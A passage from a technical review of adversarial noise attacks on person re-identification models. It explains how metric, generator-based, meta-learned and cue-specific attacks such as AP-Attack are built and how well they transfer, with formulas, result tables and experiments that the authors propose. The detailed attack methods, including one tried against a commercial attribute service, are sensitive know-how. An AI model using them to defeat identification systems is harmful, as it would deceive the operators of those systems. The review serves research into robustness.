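Lookalikes can't explain the near-total failures that Zhou and colleagues measured. A query on Market-1501 has about fifteen correct images. If one image of a lookalike ranked above all of them, the average precision would still be 84%. If fifteen images of the lookalike did, it would be 32%. For it to fall to 0.20%, about 4,000 wrong images, in a gallery of 19,732, would have to rank above the correct ones. Noise this effective makes the model rank thousands of images of people who mostly look nothing like the person in the query above the correct images.

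Lookalikes probably matter more when an attack is weak. Noise built on a surrogate usually moves an unseen model's embedding a shorter distance, which may be enough to reach someone similar but not a complete stranger. When a lookalike ranks first, the query counts as a rank-1 miss, but much of the mAP may remain intact, so comparing the two scores could help reveal this kind of failure.

### Ordinary classifiers are fooled too

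Faint noise also fools networks that sort pictures into dogs, cats and ships, where there are no shoes or hairstyles to rely on. If noise can fool almost any image network, sensitivity to small pixel changes may be enough to explain why it fools re-identification models, and their reliance on clothing may contribute little.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the best-known explanation of this sensitivity. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

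$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees with the label on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature fails this second test. It helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with changes that nobody sees. In the imaginary program, the average coat colour would be a robust feature for telling blue coats from red ones, while a faint pattern that happens to be more common in images of red coats would be non-robust.

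Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They added faint noise to each training picture until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled the picture with that class. A picture that a human would still see as a dog could now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels, where guessing would have scored 10% and normal training scored 95.3%. The new network scored 63.3% when the wrong classes had been chosen at random. It still scored 43.7% when every class was consistently replaced by one other class, even though the visible content of the training pictures was then always paired with the same wrong label. The noise must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats.

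The same idea explains why noise transfers between networks, without relying on named cues such as clothing. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so noise that reverses a feature in one network tends to reverse it in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the consistently mislabelled pictures. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by noise made for the original network.

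Other explanations of transfer have been proposed. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) summarises research that attributes it to models having decision boundaries that lie close together, or to properties such as similar architecture and high accuracy. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that the changes that fool a network span about 25 independent directions, and found that two models share a significant part of this space. They also constructed cases in which an attack doesn't transfer at all. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features.

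The objection is strong. Zhou and colleagues already showed that an attack can severely degrade a model's performance without targeting any cue, and shared non-robust features would explain why such attacks often transfer between models. Reliance on clothing adds almost nothing to the explanation of why faint noise can fool a model at all.

### What reliance could still explain

Reliance on a few cues might still explain which attacks transfer between models and which wrong person a model ranks first. For that to be true, the patterns that adversarial noise exploits would have to be linked to visible cues such as clothing, shoes and hairstyle.

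In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found evidence that non-robust features are related to robust ones. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of a visible pattern, such as a cat's whiskers, and are not just statistical accidents of the dataset. To test this, they followed Ilyas and colleagues in training networks on deliberately mislabelled pictures, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on pictures altered so that only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. They scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 24% to 31% on a nine-class collection, where guessing gives 11%.

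Some visible information might have leaked into the training, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained on images whose visible content pointed to the wrong class. These networks scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on the nine-class collection. The link is therefore real but modest, at least on CIFAR-10, and nobody has shown that it holds for re-ID.

If it does hold, a re-ID model might recognise a coat partly by its collar, seams or fabric texture. Noise could imitate traces of another coat's texture without visibly changing the coat. Models that rely on coats would tend to learn these patterns, so noise aimed at the patterns might transfer better than noise aimed at the peculiarities of one network. Springer and colleagues also found that noise made using networks trained to resist it, which depend more on visible patterns, transfers better than noise made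 using standard networks. This fits the idea that patterns linked to visible content are more widely shared between networks.

Models seem to share some non-robust features more widely than others. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) compares noise made for individual images with universal noise, a single pattern that an attacker adds to many images. Universal noise transferred much less well than noise made for individual images, even to a second network of the same type trained from a different random start. So noise aimed at clothing may not transfer between models, even though many of them rely on clothing.

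An experiment could decide between the two accounts. Researchers would first recolour or replace one cue at a time to measure how much each of several unseen models relies on it. They would then attack the models with noise aimed at a single cue and with whole-image noise of the same strength. DRDnet and the same EVA02-CLIP network with ordinary training would be a good pair to compare, because they have the same basic architecture but a change of clothes lowers their accuracy by different amounts.

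If reliance on cues explains transfer, noise aimed at coats should do much less damage to DRDnet than to its ordinary counterpart, and the difference should be larger than it is with whole-image noise. The wrong people ranked first should also resemble the right person in everything except the coat. If general sensitivity to noise is enough to explain transfer, both kinds of noise should succeed and fail on the same models, and the wrong matches should not show this pattern of resemblance.

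The experiment also needs a comparison with noise aimed at five arbitrary parts of the representation, because splitting the target into several parts might help the attack whether or not those parts correspond to clothes. Bian and colleagues' ablations compare separate cues only with whole-image and whole-sentence representations. If arbitrary parts worked as well as named cues, the success of AP-Attack would not be evidence that reliance on clothing, hair and shoes makes re-ID models easy to fool.

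## Noise attacks aimed at the whole image representation

A whole-image noise attack moves the query's embedding as far as it can within the noise limit, without targeting particular cues. This may disturb the coat, the shoes or something that no person could name. Most noise attacks on re-ID before AP-Attack work this way, as do several that appeared alongside or after it.

### Moving an embedding without a label

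An attacker could reattach the identity classifier used to train a re-ID network and alter images until it gives the wrong label. In *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) found that this did limited damage. With a noise limit of 5, it lowered the mAP of a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 from 77.52% to 52.93%, while noise aimed at the distances between images lowered it to 0.37%. Two images of the same woman can both be misclassified and still match if they stay close to each other.

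Researchers call noise aimed at distances a metric attack. The attack with which Zhou and colleagues defeated an undefended ResNet-50 was of this kind. It increases the quantity

$$L(x') = \sum_{p} d\big(f(x'), f(p)\big) - \sum_{n} d\big(f(x'), f(n)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered query, the images $p$ show the same person, and the images $n$ show the person whose images are farthest away. $L$ grows when the query moves away from its correct matches or towards this stranger. The attack repeats one update:

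$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \kappa \cdot \text{sign}\,\nabla L\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

1. It starts from the query with a little random noise added.
2. It computes the query's embedding and its distances to the images $p$ and $n$.
3. It calculates the gradient $\nabla L$, which gives for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase $L$.
4. It moves every value by a small step $\kappa$ in that direction.
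5. It clips the result, so that any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit, and returns to the second step.

Suppose a pixel starts at 120, each step changes it by 2, and the total change is limited to 8. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would make it 130, and clipping returns it to 128.

The update uses only the sign of the gradient, because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. If $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$ and $\delta_i$ the change to it, $L$ changes by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The largest increase within the limit is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which the attack achieves by moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $g_i$. This estimate holds only for small changes, so the attack recalculates the gradient after each step. When Bai and colleagues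 took a single large step instead, mAP fell only to 7.05%.

Bai and colleagues altered the gallery images and left the query alone, as if someone had tampered with the stored footage. They also reversed the sign of the step, which draws images of other people towards the query, and a search for a woman then returned images of men.

### From single images to reusable noise

The metric attack needs other images of the person, which an attacker may not have. *Open Set Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an attack that needs only the query. It pushes the query's embedding $f(x)$ towards its exact opposite, $-f(x)$. If the software compares embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, then for any gallery image $g$

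$$\cos\big(-f(x), f(g)\big) = -\cos\big(f(x), f(g)\big)$$

Three gallery images with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would end up at −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1, so the best match would rank last. Faint noise can ruin a search without fully reversing the similarities. On Market-1501, this attack lowered mAP more than attacks on class labels did, but it had no clear advantage on CIFAR-10, where the task is classification.

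All these attacks solve a new optimisation problem for every image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, instead trained a generator, a network that takes in an image and outputs noise for it in one pass. The central part of their training loss for this attack, known as Mis-Ranking, is the triplet loss with the roles swapped:

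$$L = \max(0,\; d_{\text{far}} - d_{\text{near}} + \Delta)$$

Here $d_{\text{far}}$ is the squared distance from the altered image to the farthest image of another person in the training batch, and $d_{\text{near}}$ is the squared distance to the nearest image of the same person. The loss reaches zero only when $d_{\text{far}}$ is smaller than $d_{\text{near}}$ by at least the margin $\Delta$.

With a noise limit of 16, twice the usual limit, Mis-Ranking lowered the rank-1 accuracy of AlignedReID, a model that compares people part by part, from 91.8% to 1.4% on Market-1501. With a limit of 10, the model still ranked the right person first for 24.4% of queries. Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards visual similarity to the original image to make the larger changes less noticeable.

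A more recent way to hide the noise is to change an image's frequency components, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to the picture. In *Adversarial AI through Frequency-Domain Imperceptible Attack on Person Re-Identification* (June 2026), Sattar, Bukhari and colleagues exploit the eye's lower sensitivity to certain frequencies. At its strongest, their attack reduces mAP to 3.96% for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 and to 2.52% for another network, HRNet, on the WB_WoB-ReID dataset. Pixel noise had brought a ResNet-50 below 1% seven years earlier, so any advance is in making the noise harder to see.

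Universal noise does not need even the single pass through a generator. The attacker chooses one pattern in advance to increase the metric attack's $L$ on average over many training images. *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (2019) introduced the best-known version for re-ID, MUAP. The paper showed that one pattern can seriously degrade retrieval for any query, according to the review of earlier attacks in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026).

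### Why the noise works less well on other models

Bai and colleagues tested the images that had reduced their ResNet-50 to 0.37% on five other models, all on Market-1501. The mAP of these models was between 24% and 44%, compared with 68% to 83% on clean images. Even another ResNet-50, trained with a triplet loss instead of an identity classifier, still had an mAP of 24%. A large part of the damage therefore depended on the first model's particular weights.

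Differences between the models' gradients explain much of why noise computed on a surrogate has less effect on a target model. The noise moves every pixel value in the direction that helps the attack on the surrogate, which is given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient $g_i$. On a target model with gradients $h_i$, the same noise changes $L$ by about $\varepsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(g_i)\, h_i$, so each value helps only if the two gradients have the same sign. If they agree for 60% of the values and all the gradients are equally large, the other 40% work against the attack, leaving it with 20% of the effect it would have had with the target's own gradients.

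An attacker can therefore do more damage to other models by ignoring what is peculiar to the surrogate. Bai and colleagues tried adding momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. This did slightly less damage to the ResNet-50 the noise was built on, leaving 0.76% instead of 0.37%, but more damage to each of the five other models. Building the noise on three other networks at once also helped, reducing the ResNet-50's mAP to 14.94%, compared with 22.29% for the best attack built on a single other network.

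Meta-learning attacks go further and practise transfer during training. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, introduced one called MTGA. Each exercise takes two different surrogate models and two different sets of images. The generator, with parameters $\theta$, first takes a trial step against one model:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

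The altered generator $\theta'$ then attacks the other model, and training adjusts the original $\theta$ to lower the average loss of these second attacks. A step that helps only against the first model does not lower this loss.

MTGA uses three surrogate models trained on the Duke images and takes its practice images from Duke, CUHK03 and MSMT17. To imitate models trained on other images, it also blends the surrogates' normalisation statistics, which are stored averages that reflect each network's training images.

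Bian and colleagues compared MTGA with the earlier attacks on eight unseen models, with a noise limit of 8. The table gives the average mAP after each attack. The first column uses models and queries from Duke, the second uses models and queries from Market-1501, and the last uses the Market-1501 models to search images from VIPeR.

| Attack | Surrogates | Duke | Market-1501 | VIPeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
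| None | – | 65.0% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| Mis-Ranking | 1 | 17.5% | 43.1% | 24.5% |
| MUAP | 1 | 19.9% | 39.8% | 22.8% |
| MetaAttack, noise only | 1 | 49.0% | 59.6% | 32.7% |
| Mis-Ranking | 3 | 9.6% | 31.4% | 21.4% |
| MUAP | 3 | 16.5% | 29.1% | 23.6% |
| MTGA | 3 | 7.7% | 23.3% | 18.5% |

MTGA lowers the average mAP of the Market-1501 models from 76.7% to 23.3%, a mean drop rate (mDR, the share of average mAP lost) of 69.6%. More than half of its lead over the original Mis-Ranking comes from the additional models and images, because Mis-Ranking also lowers average mAP further when it gets them, to 31.4% instead of 43.1%. MTGA is less effective against CLIP-ReID, a newer type of model built on CLIP, whose mAP falls from 89.6% to 46.8%.

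MetaAttack, an earlier meta-learning attack from 2022, combines a colour shift with universal noise. Bian and colleagues tested only the noise, so their figures understate the strength of the full attack. Against a network of the same type as its surrogate but trained on Market-1501, the noise lowered mAP from 75.5% to 4.2%, the best result of any method they tried. Against other types of network, it was the weakest attack in their table. Training on varied images evidently helped the noise transfer to new cameras, but not to new architectures.

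MUAP did about as well as Mis-Ranking in these tests, although in earlier work on ordinary classifiers, universal noise had transferred much less well than noise made for individual images. One possible reason is that MUAP includes a term meant to make it less dependent on the surrogate. Mis-Ranking's generator also has to learn patterns that work across many images, so its noise may be less specific to each image than it appears.

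### Does the noise concentrate on too few features?

The MTGA paper attributes poor transfer partly to different models attending to different regions of a person. An attack trained on one surrogate may learn to damage only the features on which that surrogate depends most, and would then fail against a model that depends on other features. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that simply pushing an embedding away from its original position may damage only the most discriminative features and leave others usable.

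Noise on the coat doesn't use up any of the change allowed on the shoes, but each pixel value can move in only one direction. If raising it would strongly shift the model's encoding of the coat, and lowering it would weakly shift the encoding of the shoes, a whole-image attack raises it. Across the image, such choices could leave the encoding of the shoes nearly intact.

Ordinary re-ID models learn the colours of people's clothing. Models that match visible-light images with near-infrared ones can't rely on those colours, so noise that mainly disrupts colour should have little effect on them. The Modality Unified Attack uses a surrogate model with separate branches for visible-light, near-infrared and thermal images. During training, it also passes visible-light images through the near-infrared branch, so that the noise has to damage features that don't depend on colour. It then pushes the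 altered embedding away from the person's average embedding in all three kinds of image. Its mean drop rates range from 24.4% to 62.7% across four search settings. The attack targets each representation as a whole, without treating items such as the coat and shoes separately.

An experiment with MTGA comes closest to testing the claim. During most practice attacks, Bian and colleagues erased the noise from a random fifth of the image's patches, so that the generator couldn't depend on damaging one region. With erasing, the mean drop rate on the Market-1501 models rose from 64.5% to 66.7%. Five of the eight models lost more mAP, one lost the same amount, and two lost slightly less. In their example heat maps, which show the regions a model responds to, noise trained without erasing shifts the model's attention to other parts of the person, while noise trained with erasing disrupts it across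 the whole figure.

This supports the claim only weakly. The gain is small, and random erasing might help for a reason other than spreading the damage over more features. The MTGA paper notes that random erasing resembles training many generators and averaging them, which would reduce dependence on the surrogate even if the damage were not spread more widely. A direct test would compare how well two noise patterns transfer when both move the surrogate's embedding equally far, but one shifts a few features and the other shifts many.

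Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, explain poor transfer without reference to features. They picture the attacker's objective as a landscape in which a greater height means a larger error. Noise that sits on a narrow peak works on the surrogate, but another model's landscape is slightly different, and the same noise may land well below its peak. Noise on a broad plateau should survive the change. Their attack, ResPA, therefore maximises a mixture of the error $J$ at the altered image $x'$ and at a neighbouring image $x^*$:

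$$(1-\gamma)\, J(x') + \gamma\, J(x^*)$$

ResPA chooses the neighbour by subtracting a running average of past gradients from the current gradient and stepping against the difference. Following the current gradient alone would tend to lead to the steepest spot nearby, which, according to Peng and colleagues, is a poor guide to the landscape as a whole.

Most of the ResPA experiments concern ordinary classifiers, but they also include attacks on queries from Market-1501 with a noise limit of 16. Noise built on a ResNet-50 lowered the average mAP of four other re-ID networks from 75.69% to 18.77%. With momentum alone, the average fell to 32.66%, and with the closest rival method, which also looks for flat regions, it fell to 19.20%. Looking for flat regions therefore seems to help, although ResPA's own refinement adds little. ResPA works on predicted labels rather than distances, so label-based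 noise can harm re-ID more than Bai and colleagues' result suggests, at least with a noise limit three times as high.

The two explanations are compatible, because a feature specific to one network could well produce a narrow peak. These experiments don't establish whether it does.

### Noise that nobody aimed at clothes

These attacks calculate the direction of every change rather than adding random noise. Wang and colleagues compared their learned noise with random noise, with the same selected pixels and a limit of 40 for both. AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy was 79.4% with random noise drawn from a bell curve, 50.7% with evenly distributed random noise, and 39.7% with learned noise. Random noise this strong is clearly harmful too, though a limit of 40 is far above what most attacks allow.

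A whole-image attack may also disturb clothing features, even if it isn't designed to. The gradient passes through whatever the embedding encodes, so if a model depends heavily on coats, changing how it encodes the coat is an efficient way to move the embedding. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that selects an eighth of the pixels to alter. Across the Market-1501 queries, the selected pixels were mostly in the upper half of the image, roughly where the upper body is.

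They conclude that this region dominates re-ID and that their method finds the sensitive places in an image. The evidence for the second point is thin, because putting random noise in the selected places instead of random ones lowered rank-1 accuracy by only 2.5 points for one kind of noise and 0.4 for the other. The upper body also includes arms, bag straps and often hair, and a pixel on a jacket can affect features unrelated to the jacket. To find out whether whole-image noise changes how a model encodes clothes, researchers would have to measure the encoding of each cue before and after the attack, as the AP-Attack team did for noise trained to change those cues.

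## Noise attacks aimed at clothing, hair and shoes separately

The Attribute-aware Prompt Attack (AP-Attack), which Bian and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, computes a separate representation of each appearance cue and trains a generator to make noise that changes all of them. This is ordinary adversarial noise that changes no pixel value by more than 8. The generator has the same design as the one in Mis-Ranking, but it is trained differently, with part of its loss remaining as long as any one cue is nearly unchanged.

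### A sentence with five gaps

Bian and colleagues describe every person with the same sentence, which has a gap for each of five cues: "A photo of a person wearing … on top, … underneath, … hairstyle, … shoes, carrying …". They chose the cues by hand as the most salient parts of a pedestrian's appearance. According to their supplement, ChatGPT drafted several versions of the sentence, and they kept the one that made the attack work best.

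A fixed sentence template suits re-ID because every image shows a person. Nearly everyone has upper-body clothing, lower-body clothing, hair and shoes, so the template can have the same blanks for each image, and only the words that fill them change. A general image classifier has to sort pictures of dogs, cars and ships, which don't share one set of features like this.

Earlier text-guided attacks on classifiers used one description for the whole object. According to Bian and colleagues, GAMA pushes an altered image towards the text description least similar to it, and PDCL-Attack learns a description for each class. In re-ID each class is a single person, so PDCL-Attack must learn a separate description for every person in the training set. Bian and colleagues argue that using one description for a whole person makes the attack concentrate on the most distinctive features and leave others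 that the model can still use. They raised the same concern about whole-image noise.

They expect the approach to work for face recognition and vehicle re-ID as well, with a sentence written for each task. For tasks with many kinds of object, they suggest that another AI model could write the descriptions.

### From an image to five pseudo-words

AP-Attack fills the gaps using textual inversion, as PromptSG does. This technique turns an image into a pseudo-word, a list of numbers that stands in for a word. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced it for text-to-image generators. Given a few pictures of a particular toy, for example, the technique adjusts the pseudo-word's numbers until the generator can reproduce the toy from a prompt containing that pseudo-word.

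Researchers later adapted textual inversion to image search. *CLIP-SCGI* (2024) uses automatically written captions to guide the pseudo-words in a re-ID model. PromptSG, by Yang and colleagues, uses one pseudo-word for a person's whole appearance, while AP-Attack uses five, one for each cue.

Small networks, called inversion networks, compute the pseudo-words. CLIP's image encoder turns an image $x$ into a feature $v$, which is a single list of numbers, and five inversion networks $f_1, \dots, f_5$ each turn $v$ into one pseudo-word:

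$$S_i = f_i(v), \quad i = 1, \dots, 5$$

The five pseudo-words go into the gaps, and CLIP's text encoder converts the completed sentence into an embedding $\hat t$, which lies in the same space as $v$. Bian and colleagues keep both encoders fixed and train only the inversion networks, so that each sentence matches images of the right person better than images of other people. For a batch of $N$ images, half of the training loss is

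$$L_{\text{i2t}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{c \in C(n)} \log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(v_n, \hat t_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\big(\text{sim}(v_n, \hat t_i)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $v_n$ is the feature of image $n$, and $\hat t_i$ is the embedding of the sentence made from image $i$. The set $C(n)$ contains the images in the batch that show the same person as image $n$, "sim" is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The other half of the loss compares each sentence with all the images. The paper omits the minus sign from both halves, but its general formulas for CLIP include it, and without it training would push matching pairs apart.

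Suppose a batch contains one image each of two people, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The first image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own sentence and 0.6 to the other person's. The fraction is then $e^{8}/(e^{8}+e^{6}) = 0.88$, and the image adds $-\log 0.88 = 0.13$ to the sum. If both sentences matched equally well, the fraction would be 0.5 and the image would add 0.69. Training therefore favours pseudo-words that distinguish people. It requires the dataset's identity numbers, but no labels for shoes or hair.

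The two encoders come from CLIP-ReID, a version of CLIP already trained for re-ID on the Duke images. Bian and colleagues chose CLIP because it learned general representations from 400 million image-text pairs, but the pseudo-words also reflect what CLIP-ReID learned about telling people apart in the Duke images. AP-Attack therefore builds its noise on two re-ID models, CLIP-ReID and the surrogate, and using both could itself help the noise transfer.

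### Training the noise

Bian and colleagues then fix the inversion networks and train the generator $G$. It adds noise to an image, $x' = x + G(x)$, within the limit of 8. The image encoder and the inversion networks process the altered image as they did the original, which gives five altered pseudo-words $S'_1, \dots, S'_5$. The loss for cue $i$ is

$$L_S^i = \max\big(0,\; \lVert S'_i - S_i^n \rVert_2 - \lVert S'_i - S_i \rVert_2 + \alpha\big)$$

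where $S_i$ is the pseudo-word for the original image, $S_i^n$ is the least similar pseudo-word for that cue among the images in the batch, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $\alpha$ is a margin. To lower this loss, the noise has to move the pseudo-word away from the original and towards the least similar one.

For example, suppose the margin is 1 and the altered pseudo-word for shoes lies 0.5 from the original and 3 from the least similar one. The loss is then 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. If further training moves the pseudo-word to 2.5 from the original and 1 from the least similar one, the formula gives 1 − 2.5 + 1 = −0.5, and the loss is zero because negative values count as zero. This image's shoes then no longer influence the training, unless a later change to the generator moves the pseudo-word back.

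The total $L_S$ is the sum of the five losses. Because each of them stops at zero separately, a large change to the coat cannot make up for unchanged shoes. The following invented numbers, again with a margin of 1, show the effect for somebody whose clothing has changed a lot and whose hair and shoes have hardly changed:

| Cue | Distance to original | Distance to least similar | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
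| Upper clothing | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower clothing | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Hair | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Shoes | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Carried item | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The losses add up to 8, all from hair, shoes and the carried item. An attack could instead join the five pseudo-words into one long list and compute a single loss. If the same stranger were least similar on every cue, the altered list would be $\sqrt{168.5} \approx 13.0$ from the original and $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ from the stranger's. The single loss would be zero, so training on this image would end with the hair and shoes almost intact.

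In AP-Attack, the five least similar pseudo-words can come from five different people, so the noise may push the image towards one person's coat and another's shoes, a combination that nobody in the batch wears.

The second part of the loss applies the same formula to the surrogate, a standard re-ID network called IDE that was trained on the Duke images:

$$L_M = \max\big(0,\; \lVert m' - m^n \rVert_2 - \lVert m' - m \rVert_2 + \alpha\big)$$

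Here $m$ and $m'$ are the surrogate's embeddings of the original and altered image, and $m^n$ is the least similar embedding in the batch. The generator learns to reduce the sum of the two parts:

$$L = L_M + L_S$$

On its own, $L_M$ would make a whole-image noise attack. AP-Attack adds the cue losses to such an attack and does not replace it.

$L_S$ compares the pseudo-words directly, so these formulas don't involve the sentence or the text encoder, even though the attack has "prompt" in its name. Language affects the noise only through the earlier training of the inversion networks.

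After training, an attacker needs only the generator, which produces noise in one pass without a description of the person. Bian and colleagues found that this takes 8.9 milliseconds per image on a graphics card and 90.3 on an ordinary processor. Training took 5.2 hours, compared with 4.0 hours with the surrogate loss alone.

### Whether the pseudo-words represent separate cues

The argument for five separate losses assumes that the third pseudo-word represents hair and the fourth represents shoes, but the design does little to guarantee this. All five inversion networks receive the same feature $v$, which summarises the whole image. The network for shoes gets no information about where the feet are, and it differs from the other four only in which gap in the sentence its pseudo-word fills.

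The training loss doesn't force each pseudo-word to describe a different part of a person's appearance either, because it depends only on the completed sentence. The loss could be low even if the first pseudo-word captured a person's whole look and the other four were the same for everyone. PromptSG's high accuracy with a single pseudo-word suggests that this is feasible.

The fixed text encoder should help each pseudo-word describe the right item. CLIP learned from real descriptions, in which a word directly before "shoes" usually describes the shoes, so a pseudo-word in that gap should match the image best if it describes them too. The strength of this effect depends on how well the encoder represents which word belongs to which item. If it treats "red coat, white shoes" much like "white coat, red shoes", the position of a gap matters little. Correlations in the training data could also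 weaken the separation between items. If most people in boots had long hair, for instance, a network could fill the gap for shoes partly from information about hair.

The attack stage has a related weakness, because the altered image affects the cue losses only through its feature $v'$, with $S'_i = f_i(v')$. If the noise moved $v'$ all the way to a stranger's feature, all five pseudo-words would become that stranger's. A strong enough whole-image attack on CLIP-ReID would therefore change every cue without treating any of them separately. The five losses matter only when the noise can move $v'$ just part of the way, because they then influence which way $v'$ moves.

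Different inversion networks can take different inputs. *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (2025) also uses more than one inversion network to describe the content and style of computer-generated images. It computes the content pseudo-word from the feature of the whole image and the style pseudo-words from selected local regions. Similarly, a variant of AP-Attack could give the shoe network only features from around the feet.

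Researchers could test how well the existing networks separate the cues by recolouring only the shoes in many images and measuring how far each of the five pseudo-words moves. They could then do the same for the other cues. If the networks separate the cues well, each edit should mainly move its own pseudo-word. If all five move together, AP-Attack might still be a strong attack, but the labels "hair" and "shoes" would poorly describe how it works.

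### The word-cloud check

To check the pseudo-words against ordinary words, Bian and colleagues used a separate list for each cue:

| Cue | Words in the list | Of which colours | Examples of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper clothing | 23 | 11 | hoodie, coat, checkered |
| Lower clothing | 17 | 11 | jeans, shorts, tights |
| Hair | 7 | 3 | long, short, wavy |
| Shoes | 14 | 10 | boots, sneakers, leather |
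| Carried item | 14 | 10 | backpack, suitcase, "nobag" |

A word cloud shows the two words from the list that are most similar to each pseudo-word. Font sizes range from 14 points for the most similar word to 4 points for the least similar, according to the supplement.

The words generally fit the unaltered images and change for most cues after the attack, so the pseudo-words plausibly contain information about clothes and hair. But the examples are a small selection of images, with no count of how often the words are right. The method also produces two words even if none fits, and the top word appears in large type even if its similarity is low.

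Some correct answers would occur by chance. The list for hair has seven words, so for somebody with short black hair, two words drawn at random would include "short" or "black" in 11 of 21 cases (52%). The changes after an attack are also hard to interpret, because a tiny shift can swap "black" and "brown" if they are almost equally similar to a pseudo-word.

Most importantly, the separate lists hide any mixing between cues. The pseudo-word for shoes is compared only with words for shoes, so it can never match "hoodie", even if it mostly represents a hoodie. Colours could reveal such mixing, because most of them appear in several lists. For people in red coats and white shoes, one could count how often the pseudo-word for shoes is closer to "red" than to "white". The attribute labels that Lin and colleagues added to Market-1501 and the Duke images would allow similar counts over thousands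 of images.

### Steering an image towards a chosen description

AP-Attack moves an image away from its original cues but doesn't let the attacker choose what the image will resemble. *R2TUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that allows this choice. It targets text-image re-ID, the search for people by written description. The attacker supplies an image and a false description, and the attack produces noise that makes the model match the image to whoever fits that description.

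A network combines the image with the false description over several layers, with an adjustable weight for the text. During training, one pair of losses moves the altered image closer to the false description and further from the true one. These losses compare the image with whole descriptions, so a coat or a pair of shorts affects them only as part of the full description. AP-Attack instead has a separate loss for each cue, but it uses no description once the generator is trained.

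R2TUA also changes how the noise stays within its limit. With ordinary clipping, the gradient is zero for any value beyond $\varepsilon$, so training gets no signal about how to correct it. R2TUA replaces clipping with a smooth function of the unclipped change $z$:

$$C(z) = \frac{\varepsilon z}{\big(\varepsilon^{2k} + z^{2k}\big)^{1/(2k)}}$$

With $k = 10$ and a limit of 8, a change of 4 stays at 4, a change of 8 becomes 7.7, and a change of 16 becomes almost exactly 8. The gradient is about 0.48 at the limit and below one millionth at twice the limit, so the function helps mainly with values close to the limit.

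The supplement to *R2TUA* (2026) reports tests against RaSa, a text-image re-ID model, on CUHK-PEDES, a dataset of pedestrian images with written descriptions. With the smooth function, rank-1 accuracy was 0.11% in the untargeted test, where a low score means a successful attack. It was 89.43% in the targeted test, where rank-1 measures matches with the false description. Ordinary clipping gave 2.21% and 79.54%, so the smooth function helped most with making an image match a chosen description.

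These results show that faint noise can make a model match a person to specific false clothing, but not that the same noise would fool an image-to-image re-ID model. A text-image model is trained to match pictures with words for clothes, so noise guided by such words directly attacks the comparison the model performs. Most of the re-ID models that AP-Attack targets never process text.

The same supplement describes a test on a commercial online service from the Chinese company Baidu that lists people's attributes. The false description was of a man in a yellow coat and blue shorts. With a noise limit of 8, the service's labels for lower clothing became inconsistent. With a limit of 16, it made more mistakes and its gender label also changed. This gives some support to the idea that such noise affects clothing cues in unfamiliar systems, but the test illustrates the effect on a few images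 and gives no error rate, and the service does not match people across cameras.

### Attacking the list of attributes itself

ASL-PAR, an attack by Kong and colleagues, also targets attribute recognition, by swapping labels within a part of the body. It attacks PromptPAR, a model built on CLIP that answers yes or no for each attribute in a fixed list. Kong and colleagues sort the attributes into six groups: gender, head, upper body, lower body, feet and hands. If two of five upper-body attributes are present, for example, the attack aims to have the model mark those two as absent and two of the other three as present. For gender, it reverses the label. They argue that these mistakes look like reasonable errors and are harder to notice.

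Training then adjusts a single noise pattern, shared by all images in a dataset, to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{sim}}$$

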